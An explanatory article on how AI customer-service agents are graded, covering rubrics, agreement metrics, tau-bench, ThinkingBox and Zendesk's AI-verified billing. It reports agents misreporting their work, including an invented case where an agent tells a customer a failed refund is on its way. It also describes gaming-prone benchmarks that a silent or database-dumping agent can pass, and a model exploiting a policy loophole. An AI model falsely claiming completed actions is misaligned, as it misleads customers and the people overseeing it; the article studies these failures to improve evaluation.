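# Automated grading of AI customer-service agents, and whether an AI can grade its own conversations

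## How customer-service conversations are graded

Automated grading of customer service uses software to score conversations between a company and its customers on whether the customer's problem was solved and whether the representative followed the company's rules. For most of the history of call centres, people scored conversations handled by other people. Now AI agents handle many of these conversations. An agent is a language model that talks to the customer and can use tools to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. Companies increasingly use language models to do the scoring too. The grader may be an unrelated model, another model from the same developer, or the same model grading its own conversations.

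The human practice comes first here, because automated graders copy its scorecards and inherit its disputes.

### What a human reviewer does

A quality reviewer listens to a recorded call or reads a chat, then fills in a scorecard, which is a fixed list of mostly yes-or-no questions. For example, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the US Medicare programme, uses contractors to answer calls from doctors and hospitals. Its *Updates to Pub. 100-09, Chapter 6 Beneficiary and Provider Communications Manual* (2023) sets the rules for monitoring those calls. Reviewers use an official scorecard to score five calls per representative per month, drawn at random across days and weeks. Each quarter, at least 93% of the monitored calls must earn a "Yes" for knowledge, customer skills and adherence to the Privacy Act.

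Five calls a month is a small sample. If a representative mishandles one call in five, the chance that five random calls include no mishandled one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the reviewer would have nothing to report in about one month out of three. Medicare's rule is not unusually lax. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) puts the share of calls usually reviewed at under 5%. All three researchers work at Observe.AI, which sells software for this kind of review.

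Reviewers can estimate an AI agent's overall pass rate from a small sample of its conversations. If the agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and reviewers read a random 1,000, the pass rate in the sample will usually be within about two percentage points of the true rate, provided the true rate is near 90%. But the company does not learn which of the other 99,000 conversations went wrong, so it cannot go back and fix them.

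Reviewers sometimes disagree about how to score a call. CMS requires its contractors to hold monthly calibration sessions to keep scoring fair and consistent, and for its national sessions it prefers calls that will provoke discussion over perfect ones. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measuring agreement between raters, lists vague instructions, too little training, and subjective questions as possible causes of low agreement. Calibration sessions can tighten the instructions and train the reviewers, but they help much less with a question such as "did the representative show enough empathy?", because two competent reviewers may answer it differently.

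### Why companies want to replace the reviewer

Companies automate grading mostly to cover more conversations and reduce costs. In *AI mastery in customer care*, McKinsey estimates that largely automated review could reach more than 90% accuracy, against 70 to 80% for manual scoring, and save more than half of what companies spend on quality assurance. These are a consultancy's estimates from its own early projects, and McKinsey does not say what counted as the right answer. This is a serious omission, because "90% accurate" has no definite meaning until a company has settled how to decide which reviewer is right when two disagree about a call. A third reviewer usually makes that decision.

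AI agents add a reason to automate grading besides the cost of labour. A company that swaps the model behind its agent, or edits the agent's instructions, can change every conversation at once, and monthly sampling is too slow to check such changes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that teams without automated tests face weeks of testing whenever a stronger model comes out.

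### Code checks, model graders and people

Anthropic's guide sorts graders into three kinds, and the sorting holds for customer service generally.

A code check is an ordinary program that tests a fixed condition, such as whether the refund table contains an entry for the order or whether the agent called the identity check. It is fast and cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it applies the condition literally. When Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 was first tested on CORE-Bench, a benchmark scored by a program, it got 42%, partly because the check rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed several such faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score rose to 95%.

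A model grader is a language model instructed to score the conversation. It can handle questions that no program can, such as whether an explanation was clear. But it may give a different answer on a second run, and Anthropic advises comparing its scores closely with those of human experts before relying on it. Human graders remain the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive.

The evidence available to a grader matters at least as much as the type of grader. The transcript records the conversation and, if the company logs them, the agent's tool calls. The outcome is the state of the company's systems afterwards. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end a conversation by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

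### One refund, six verdicts

Anthropic's guide outlines a test in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, called the refund tool for no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, and whether the refund was recorded as processed. A model grades the agent's empathy, the clarity of its explanation, and whether its reply is based on the policy it retrieved.

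Graders of this sort could be given the following invented conversation. A customer writes that a pair of $84 headphones arrived broken, the second pair to arrive that way, and asks for a refund. The agent apologises, verifies the customer's identity, retrieves the refund policy and calls the refund tool with the right amount. The payment system returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way and should arrive within five days, and sends a confirmation. The customer thanks the agent and leaves.

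| Grader | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code check on tool calls | Which tools the agent called, and with what amounts | Pass: right tools, amount under the limit |
| Code check on the outcome | Payment records | Fail: there is no refund |
| Model grader, messages only | What the customer and agent wrote | Pass: polite, clear, problem apparently solved |
| Model grader with the tool log | Messages, tool calls and their results | Fail, if it connects the error with the promise |
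| Person reading the chat | Messages only | Probably pass |
| Person with access to the payment system | Messages and payment records | Fail |

A human reviewer who reads only the chat makes the same mistake as a model that reads only the chat, because the decisive fact isn't in it. For about the first five days, the customer would probably have given the conversation a good rating too.

Outcome checks also miss some failures. If the agent refunds $84 for headphones bought eight months ago, when the policy allows refunds only within thirty days, a check that the refund was processed will still pass the conversation. If the refund is correct but the agent insults the customer, the payment records will be in order, and only a grader that reads the messages would catch the problem.

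Benchmarks such as τ-bench can grade an agent by checking the database after a test conversation, because someone has written down in advance what the records should look like. Live conversations have no such answer key. A company knows whether it paid a refund but doesn't automatically know whether it should have, which is why model graders do so much of the grading of live conversations.

### How to build a model grader

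The builder starts with a rubric, the written standard that the model applies. Microsoft's *Agent evaluations measure quality. Graders define it* describes the version in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents. The builder writes instructions in plain language and then a set of labels, each marked as a pass or a fail. The labels must cover every case without overlapping. Microsoft's example grades an agent that answers employees' HR questions. "Compliant" is the only passing label. The failing labels cover speculation about outcomes, giving advice instead of describing the process, privacy violations and unprofessional tone. A reply that predicts disciplinary action against a manager is labeled "Speculative" and fails. One reply can break several rules, so the instructions also rank the main violations, with privacy first, so that the grader always has one label to return.

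Microsoft reports accuracy above 98% for such graders across 540 conversations when the instructions and labels were clear. This is the vendor's own figure, and Microsoft, like McKinsey, doesn't say who or what supplied the right answers. The accompanying advice is more useful than the number. Anthropic gives similar advice and also recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence and using a separate grader for each quality.

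*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) describes a grader from Dialpad, a vendor of call-centre software, for agents that follow a set workflow. As evidence, the grader receives the agent's instructions, the company's policies, the conversation and the log of tool calls. A grader with this material has a fair chance of catching the problem in the headphone example, because the error message is in the log.

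Extra information can make grading worse. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took 3,000 real transcripts of human representatives, changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the representative's name, and put the same yes-or-no questions to 18 language models. The answers flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of cases, depending on the model. Background about the representative's past performance had the largest effect, with flips in up to 16.4% of cases, but builders can leave it out of the prompt. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

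The grader's answers also need a format. A pass or fail is easy to act on but doesn't show how close the conversation came to the pass mark. A rating from 1 to 5 keeps that detail, but someone must then define what separates a 3 from a 4 and which ratings pass. Dialpad's workflow grader uses both formats. It returns a verdict on whether the agent completed the task, a yes or no on whether the agent claimed actions it never took, and five ratings from 1 to 5. A fixed rule then passes the conversation if the agent completed the task, correctly transferred the customer or recognised a request outside its scope; if adherence to the workflow scored at least 4; and if the grader found no invented actions. The headphone conversation should fail on that last condition. The rule doesn't use the rating for compliance with guardrails, the limits on what the agent may do, so in principle a conversation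 could score 1 out of 5 there and still pass.

Finally, a grader can assess conversations one at a time or compare them in pairs. Comparing pairs suits a company that is choosing between two versions of its agent, since it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to say how good either one is. It doesn't show whether the agent handled a particular refund correctly. It is also subject to position bias, a tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position, either first or second. Laskar and colleagues showed five models the same pairs of AI-written summaries and action items in both orders. Gemini-3.8-Flash chose the same text in both orders for 83.5% of pairs. GPT-6-Luna-Decisions is a decision model, a type that returns one of a fixed set of answers with a probability and writes no text. It chose the same text for only 48.9% of pairs, and for another 45.6% it chose the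 first text both times.

### How to measure whether a grader is right

Agreement is the share of conversations on which the grader and the people give the same verdict. This measure can be badly misleading in customer service because most conversations are fine.

In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, human reviewers pass 90 and fail 10, and are assumed for now to be right. A grader that passes all 100 agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time but catches none of the failures. A second grader passes 85 of the 90 good conversations and 5 of the 10 bad ones, so it also agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time but catches half of the failures.

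The two graders differ in their true-pass rate, which is the share of truly good conversations that a grader passes, and their false-pass rate, which is the share of truly bad ones that it passes. Both rates are 100% for the grader that passes everything. The other grader has a true-pass rate of 94% and a false-pass rate of 50%. A company that knows both rates can also correct the overall pass rate that its grader reports.

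Cohen's kappa compresses the comparison into one number by discounting the agreement that chance would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters gave their verdicts independently, at the same overall pass rates. For the grader that passes everything, pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The second grader passes 90 conversations in all, so pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. By the guide's rule of thumb, values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong.

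Laskar and colleagues compared the pass verdicts of smaller graders with those of GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model that served as the reference. The decision model Clef agreed with the reference on 90.0% of conversations, and JEV, another decision model, agreed on 86.1%. However, Clef had a lower kappa than JEV, at 0.49 compared with 0.53.

Kappa can also mislead when failures are rare, because a single disagreement can swing the figure. *ragR* (2026), which presents software for assessing AI answers that draw on retrieved documents, reports that two human annotators checked 30 statements and disagreed about one. Their kappa was 0 because one of them had marked every statement as supported. It is safer to look at the raw counts alongside kappa.

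Ratings on a scale need other measures. Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together; Spearman's version compares only the order in which they rank the conversations. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't show whether one grader is more lenient than the other. When Dialpad's team had models rate how faithful summaries were to their source, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions had a correlation of 0.68 with the reference scores and Gemini-3.8-Flash had 0.67. But on the five-point scale, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions averaged 0.07 points below the reference, while Gemini-3.8-Flash averaged 0.68 points above it. With a pass mark of 4, they would pass quite different numbers of summaries.

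AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a grader's scores or probabilities separate good conversations from bad ones, without needing a pass mark. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It can also test whether a model is more confident in its correct verdicts than in its incorrect ones. Laskar and colleagues got 0.69 to 0.92 for the larger decision models when the models classified calls and similar material. When three of those models chose between two texts, the range was 0.57 to 0.66, not far above guessing.

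### Why the MT-Bench figure does not carry over

Much of the early confidence in model graders comes from one result. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with people's preferences and found that they matched more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This gave developers a reason to replace paid human graders with models. But the result is almost useless for predicting how well a model will grade customer-service conversations, partly because GPT-4 is now an old model.

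One difference is the baseline. Choosing at random between two answers matches the human preference about half the time, leaving ties aside, so 80% agreement is well above chance. At a service desk where 90% of conversations are good, a grader that passes every conversation is already right 90% of the time.

The task is also different. The better of two answers may still be bad, and a company that wants to know whether an agent broke its refund policy needs more than a preference between them. The text is also only part of the product, unlike in a chatbot's essay, and in the headphone case it was the misleading part.

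Laskar and colleagues' results show that a model can be good at choosing between two outputs but much worse at grading conversations, and vice versa. Against the same reference model, Gemini-3.8-Flash reached a kappa of 0.64 when choosing between pairs of summaries or action items, the best of the 22 models, but only 0.44 when judging whether an agent's conversation should pass. GPT-5.6-Luna reached 0.47 on the pairs and 0.65 on the conversations. The two tasks used different material, and the reference was a model rather than a panel of people, so these results are weak evidence of how well either model agrees with humans. They are still a good reason not to choose a conversation grader by its record on pairs.

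### Degrees of self-grading

None of this yet depends on who wrote the conversation. Self-grading means that the model which produced a conversation also scores it, and it can happen at close quarters or at some distance. From the closest arrangement to the most distant:

1. Same reply. The agent writes its answer and a score for that answer in one output, for instance a message followed by a field that marks the issue as solved.
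2. Later in the same conversation. Once the customer has gone, a further prompt asks the model to grade what happened. Everything it wrote is still in its context, labelled as its own.
3. Same model, fresh conversation. A program copies the transcript into a new prompt with grading instructions. The model has no record of having written it, but the trained network is the same.
4. Same model family. A sibling does the grading, perhaps a smaller or newer model from the same developer.
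5. Different model, different developer.

A sibling is strictly an outside grader, since it is a different model, but how independent it is remains an open question. The grader's distance from the agent matters because it affects which of the agent's errors the grader is likely to repeat. Suppose the agent in the headphone case mistook the payment error for a success. If it is asked to grade itself in the same conversation, its own statement that the refund is on its way is in the context and appears to confirm the refund. In a fresh conversation, the prompt can present that statement as a claim to check, but the same model may well misread the payment error again. A model from another developer might not, but if it sees only the messages between the agent and the customer, and not the payment error, it will pass the conversation as readily as the agent would.

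Laskar and colleagues found a little evidence that graders do not noticeably favor the verdicts of models from their own family. They ranked their 22 graders by agreement with GPT-6.1-Sol and again by agreement with Claude-Sonnet-5.5, and the two rankings were nearly identical. A Gemini model came first when GPT was the reference, and two GPT models tied for first when Claude was. The comparison did not test whether graders are more lenient on work by models from their own family.

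## Checking what the agent did: τ-bench and database tests

Checking the company's records avoids the problem of self-grading, because the agent's opinion of its work doesn't change what is in the database. The check requires knowing what the database should contain, so test builders invent the customer, the records and the right answer in advance. The best-known test of this kind for customer service is τ-bench (Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark), which Sierra, a company that sells AI service agents, released in June 2024.

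### How a τ-bench task works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes two invented businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 test tasks. The airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks.

In one of the shop tasks, a language model plays a customer called Mei Davis. According to its private instructions, she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent can't see these instructions and has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

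The agent does see the shop's policy, under which a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis can't do both. It also has tools for looking up and changing orders, and the simulated customer can't see how it uses them. The tools enforce some rules, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules, such as the airline's baggage allowances, without that help.

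When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with a goal state that a person wrote beforehand. For Davis, the only change should be a return of the water bottle, refunded to her credit card. The program then searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts she asked about. The score, which the researchers call the reward, is the product of the two checks:

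reward = action check × information check

Each check is worth 0 or 1, and the agent must pass both to get any credit. If it processes the return correctly but gets one of the savings wrong, it scores 0, the same as an agent that did nothing useful. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that verifies the customer and then fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once. Partial credit helps a developer find the weak step, but all-or-nothing scoring is closer to how the customer sees the result.

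The agent can look up anything, in any order, as long as the database ends in the right state. This test only works if each task has one right ending. The researchers therefore drafted each customer's instructions, ran an agent on the task, read the conversation and removed any ambiguity from the instructions, then repeated the process. They ran every shop task more than 40 times. They also checked samples of 50 failed airline conversations and found that the simulated customer caused at most 4% of the errors.

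A good score doesn't necessarily show that the agent follows the company's policy. Yao and colleagues took the policy document away from an agent built on GPT-4o, and its success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Common sense was evidently enough for most of the shop tasks it could do. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

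The database also doesn't record some violations. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it processes a return, but the final records look the same whether it asked or not. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 is necessary for a good conversation but may not be sufficient.

### Succeeding every time

An agent may handle a task correctly on one attempt and botch it on the next. A customer gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c out of n trials, the estimate for that task is:

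pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. For pass^4, there are 15 ways to choose four trials from the six successes and 70 ways to choose four from all eight, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives about 0.32, but with so few trials this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

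An older measure, pass@k, gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Here pass@4 is 1, because only two trials failed and any four must include a success. This measure suits a programmer who can run a tool four times and keep the version that works, but not a customer-service agent handling a refund.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with a 75% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of about 0.32. If another agent always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^4 is 0.75. A company could safely use the second agent if it could recognise the tasks the agent fails and send those customers to people. This wouldn't work for the first agent, because it might fail in any conversation. In the original tests, GPT-4o succeeded on over 60% of single attempts at the shop's tasks,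 but its pass^8 was under 25%.

### ThinkingBox and the quiet room

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* begins with a failure much like the one in the headphone case. A traveller asks an agent to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent finds the reservation and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty, as the traveller learns at check-in. Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a system for running and scoring agents, to catch such failures.

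Every attempt at the quiet-room task starts from the same records, in which the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. The simulated traveller gives the booking reference and the preference only when the agent asks. Afterwards, a program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the correct one. To pass, the agent must have added the request to the booking and marked the ticket as solved with the right resolution. Because the comparison covers the whole database, an unwanted change also fails the task.

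The records don't show whether the agent met one requirement, which is to tell the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. The agent could say this in many ways, so a search for a fixed phrase would reject good answers. ThinkingBox uses a model grader for that single yes-or-no question and code for everything else. This division is sensible because code checks the database fields directly, so an agent's eloquence can't affect that part of the grade.

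Microsoft and Toloka, a data company, wrote 507 tasks for five fictional organisations, including a car insurer and an online bank. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. Results for three of the models show that the average success rate is a poor guide to consistency.

| Model | Average success rate | Succeeded at least once in 20 | Succeeded all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
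| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

GPT-5.4 had the best average of the 12. Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had nearly the same average, but Kimi-K2.6 solved more tasks at least once and very few of them reliably. Success also varied greatly by type of business. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 74.9% of attempts at the retail tasks and 14.7% at the car insurance tasks, so an insurer would learn little from its retail score. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures may not reflect the best current performance.

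Microsoft also sorted the failed attempts by their main cause. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover. In 12.1% the agent made the wrong change, in 7.9% its reply was at fault, and in 2.5% it never attempted the required change. These categories don't show how often an agent that failed told the customer the job was done, which is the failure ThinkingBox was built to catch. That number matters because a traveller who knows the request failed can call the hotel.

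### The agent that does nothing

Code checks also make mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that an agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

These tasks are deliberately impossible. For instance, a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The database stays the same whether the agent correctly refuses or says nothing, so the program can't distinguish between the two.

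The GPT-4o agent had scored about 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing, so it must have failed some tasks where it should have left the records alone.

Zhu and colleagues found a smaller flaw in the information check. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the right answer is a piece of text copied from the database, and the program only checks whether the agent's messages contain it. An agent that sent the customer the entire database would pass, although in a real company that would be a serious data breach.

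The audit shows that the airline scale effectively starts at 38%, so a score of 50% is much less impressive than it looks. It doesn't show that working agents got their scores by either trick. Benchmark builders can easily find this sort of problem by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score next to the others. They can fix it by also requiring the agent to tell the customer that it couldn't make the change, a condition like ThinkingBox's question about the quiet room.

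Zhu and colleagues recommend that any test that compares records use a goal state complex enough that a trivial change won't match it, check the records that should stay the same, and accept every result a successful agent could reach. The last recommendation is the hardest to satisfy because the person writing the goal has to anticipate every good solution.

### Good work that fails the test

Anthropic gives an example of the writer missing one. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the expected one. The records didn't match the goal state, so the attempt counted as a failure.

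Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user, and it probably was. It's less clear whether the agent should have passed. An airline might not want its own agent to find loopholes for passengers, and Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of its own model. The test's builders had never decided what an agent should do when the policy permits something the company probably didn't intend. A company that uses an agent to serve customers needs to decide this itself, because comparing databases can't settle it.

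Tests that prescribe the agent's steps reject good work more often. In Microsoft's example, a test requires an agent to look up the booking, look up the customer's profile, change the booking and update the ticket, in that order. An agent that reads the ticket first, or skips an unnecessary look at the profile, fails even if the final records are perfect. Microsoft and Anthropic both advise checking the result rather than the steps. The exception is a step that the rules require, such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund.

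An agent's score can depend heavily on the grading rule. In *T1-BENCH*, Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models at the US bank Capital One. Their simulated customers used 11 kinds of service, such as flights, hotels and restaurants, alone and in 14 combinations. To pass, an agent had to make every tool call in a reference solution, with all the right details, and get identical results from the tools. The best model, Gemma4-31B-IT, had a pass^3 of 41%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 34%. No model passed any scenario that combined eight or eleven services.

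A model grader, given the whole conversation including the tool calls and their results, rated the same agents highly for helpfulness. Opus 4.6 averaged 4.98 out of 5, and GPT-5.4-nano scored 4.38 despite a pass^3 of only 7%.

Neither grader is very trustworthy on its own here. The code check can reject an agent that reached the right booking through a different search. It also tests only whether the expected calls are present, so an agent that made an extra, unwanted booking could pass. The model grader rated helpfulness and coherence rather than whether the agent did the job, and its ratings hardly distinguish the agents when nearly all of them score close to 5.

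Winata and colleagues had six people rate 60 of the conversations for the same two qualities. The model grader's scores correlated moderately with theirs, at 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.46 for coherence. But the raters weren't asked whether the agent had completed the task, so their ratings don't show how many of the code check's failures were real. A company whose graders disagree like this should read some of the conversations that one passes and the other fails.

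### New task files and current scores

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. A cleaned version of τ-bench's airline test, described on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. The other 24 had faults such as incorrect passenger details, ambiguous instructions, or dates in the past that made the requested action impossible. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail. On the 26 remaining tasks, the best agent on Princeton's leaderboard succeeds 83.1% of the time. Each task is worth almost four percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little.

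Sierra released *τ²-bench* in June 2025 and tells users of the original *τ-bench* code to switch to it. *τ²-bench* adds a telecom helpdesk where the customer has to do some of the work. The agent can change a setting on the account, for example, but only the customer can restart the phone. Agents' success rates were up to 25 percentage points lower when the agents had to guide a customer through such steps than when they did everything themselves. Sierra also audited its simulated customers and fixed several faults, such as ending conversations too early.

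A third version followed in March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, it corrects wrong answers and ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon and from outside contributors, including Anthropic, whose models are regularly tested on the benchmark. The *tau3-bench* (2026) listing on Harbor, a platform for running such tests, gives 375 tasks across airline, retail, telecom and banking.

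The banking tasks are much harder than the others. The bank's rules and procedures are spread across 698 documents, and the agent learns of some tools by reading them. Success still depends on the database, for example on whether the agent froze a card and opened a dispute. When Sierra released the test, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. Supplying exactly the right documents raised success only to 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in understanding and applying the rules.

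Sierra compared text and voice agents on the same tasks. Text agents scored about 85% when they reasoned before replying and about 54% when they didn't. Voice agents scored 26 to 38% under realistic conditions, with background noise, interruptions and a poor phone line. Many failed at the start because they misheard a name or an email address and couldn't verify the caller. Barres, first author of the τ²-bench paper, reported in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap to text agents without reasoning.

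These figures predate the newest models. They also can't be compared directly with scores from 2024, because Sierra has changed both the tasks and the answer keys.

### What code can check in live service

Microsoft points out that comparing final records works only when the test controls the initial records and every way they can change. A company serving real customers controls neither, because other employees edit the same order, a warehouse updates the order's status, and a customer opens a second chat.

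A bigger problem is that the database doesn't show what a real customer wanted. If Mei Davis were a real customer, the order database would look the same after the agent exchanged her furniture, whether or not she wanted the exchange. Many conversations also don't change any records. If a customer asks whether a warranty covers water damage, a wrong answer leaves the same database as a right one.

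The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* reports that companies are nevertheless adopting code checks. Some of these are quite shallow. Salesforce (2025) offers two kinds for testing agents built with its Agentforce software. One checks whether the reply contains, equals, starts with or ends with given text, and the other compares numbers in the reply. Both help confirm that an agent quotes the right price. But a check that the reply contains the word "refund" would pass the agent in the headphone case.

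Other vendors want checks to go further. *Agent Eval Systems* (Lei, 2026) describes the approach of Mercor, which builds evaluations for companies. Mercor calls its graders verifiers. A verifier is a separate program or agent that inspects a piece of work, scores it from 0 to 1 and explains the score. It can examine the steps the agent took, what the agent produced, or what changed in outside systems.

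That last kind can be very useful in live service, even when the ideal outcome is unknown. The simplest check compares the agent's claims with the records. A model grader answers a narrow question, such as whether the agent told the customer that a refund was on its way, and a program then looks for the refund in the records.

Code can also check every change an agent makes against the company's rules. It can flag a refund larger than the purchase price, a second refund for the same order, or a refund after the time limit. Rules this clear are better built into the refund tool, as τ-bench does with payment methods, so that the tool rejects forbidden refunds and the grader doesn't have to check for them.

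Microsoft's breakdown of failures suggests another inexpensive check. Most failed attempts involved an unresolved tool error or lookup, so a program could flag every conversation in which the agent's last attempt to change something returned an error. A person or a model grader would still have to read the flagged conversations, because in some of them the agent will have explained the problem honestly or passed the customer to a colleague.

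A company can also turn its worst live conversations into tests. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Someone who knows the policy decides what the agent should have done and writes the goal state that the live conversation lacked. The company can then run the test before it next changes the agent.

All of these checks would miss an agent that wrongly turns a customer down. Suppose the headphones arrived broken ten days after the sale, and the agent says they are too old for a refund. The agent has not claimed to issue a refund, broken a refund limit or received a tool error, and the database is unchanged. As with the silent agent on τ-bench's airline tasks, the records look the same whether the refusal was right or wrong. To catch the mistake, a grader has to check the conversation against the policy and the order date.

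## Zendesk: an AI check decides what customers pay

Live conversations have no answer key, but a vendor that charges for each solved problem has to judge whether each conversation solved one. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software and the AI agents that work in it, uses a language model to make this judgment. If the model judges that the agent solved the problem, the company using the agent pays. Zendesk calls that company its customer, but here "buyer" means the company that pays, and "customer" still means the person with the problem.

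### What counts as a resolution

A conversation qualifies for review only if the agent has answered a real request and the customer doesn't follow up for 72 hours. A language model then reads the conversation to confirm that the agent resolved the request satisfactorily. If the conversation passes, Zendesk labels it a "verified resolution" and charges the buyer for it. If it fails, Zendesk labels it a "contained resolution" and doesn't charge.

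The buyer also pays nothing when a human employee has to finish the job, even if the agent collected the customer's details first. Spam and conversations that contain only small talk or system messages are also free.

Zendesk mentions the text of the conversation as the model's evidence, but not the log of tool calls or the buyer's own records. In the headphone case, the text would show a polite agent, a promised refund and a grateful customer.

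Zendesk doesn't publish the price of a verified resolution. The figures on its sample invoices are placeholders, and buyers have to ask its sales team for the real ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists Zendesk's automated resolutions at $1.50 each in its software marketplace, but buyers on the new pricing may pay a different amount.

Each plan includes an allowance of $2 to $10 a month for each employee with a seat, up to $5,000 a year. A buyer with 20 seats on the Suite Enterprise plan gets $200 a month, enough for 133 resolutions at $1.50. By default, the AI agents keep working after the allowance runs out, and Zendesk bills the buyer for the extra resolutions. The buyer can have the agents stop instead, which sends more customers to human staff.

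### Which model does the checking

Zendesk (2026) announced an expansion of its outcome-based pricing and said that a "dedicated AI evaluation model" independently confirms every resolution it charges for. It didn't name the model or its developer, or explain how it relates to the model that runs the agent. "Dedicated" could mean a separately trained model, or the agent's own model with different instructions. OpenAI says Zendesk tests models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and picks the best for each use, which is consistent with either meaning.

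Without that information, it is unclear whether the check is self-grading or done by an outside grader, but Zendesk runs both the agent and the check.

### What changed in May 2026

Zendesk introduced the current categories on May 18, 2026, but a language model was already checking many conversations. Under the earlier rules, Zendesk generally charged for a chat with its standard agent after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation had found the agent's response relevant. For its advanced chat agents, the check ran by default two hours after the customer's first message. As under the current rules, conversations with the advanced agents that failed the check were free.

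Zendesk counted some automatic replies as resolutions without the check. This happened when the software sorted an incoming request by topic, language or mood, sent an automatic reply, and nobody wrote back within 72 hours. Zendesk has now stopped charging for these replies, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026).

The same announcement changed how Zendesk calculates the automated resolution rate, which managers see on their dashboard. The rate used to include only verified resolutions. Now it includes contained ones as well:

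old rate = verified / (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified) × 100

new rate = (contained + verified) / (unassisted + escalated + contained + verified) × 100

"Unassisted" conversations contain only small talk or system messages. Suppose an agent has 1,000 conversations in a month: 100 unassisted, 300 escalated to a person, 200 contained and 400 verified. The old rate is 40% and the new rate is 60%, although the agent's work and the number of billable resolutions are the same. Zendesk warned buyers that the rate might rise. It is also relabelling up to two years of past conversations, so the dashboard should be consistent over time but won't match a figure copied into a report in April.

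The new rate makes the agent look better than it is, because it counts contained conversations that the verifying model failed. Zendesk's own guide to the metric, *Automated resolution rate*, advises leaving out abandoned chats and "contained" interactions in which the user gives up. A manager who wants to know how often the agent solves problems should start from the verified count and correct it against human labels.

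Zendesk is introducing the new pricing more slowly than the new labels. According to its *Documentation resources for understanding automated resolution usage*, Zendesk is running two pricing models at once and typically moves a buyer to the new one at renewal, with 30 days' notice. A Suite Enterprise plan used to include 15 resolutions per seat per month. The $10 allowance that replaces them would pay for only six at $1.50 each, so the buyer needs to know the new price before renewing.

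### Intercom charges when the customer leaves

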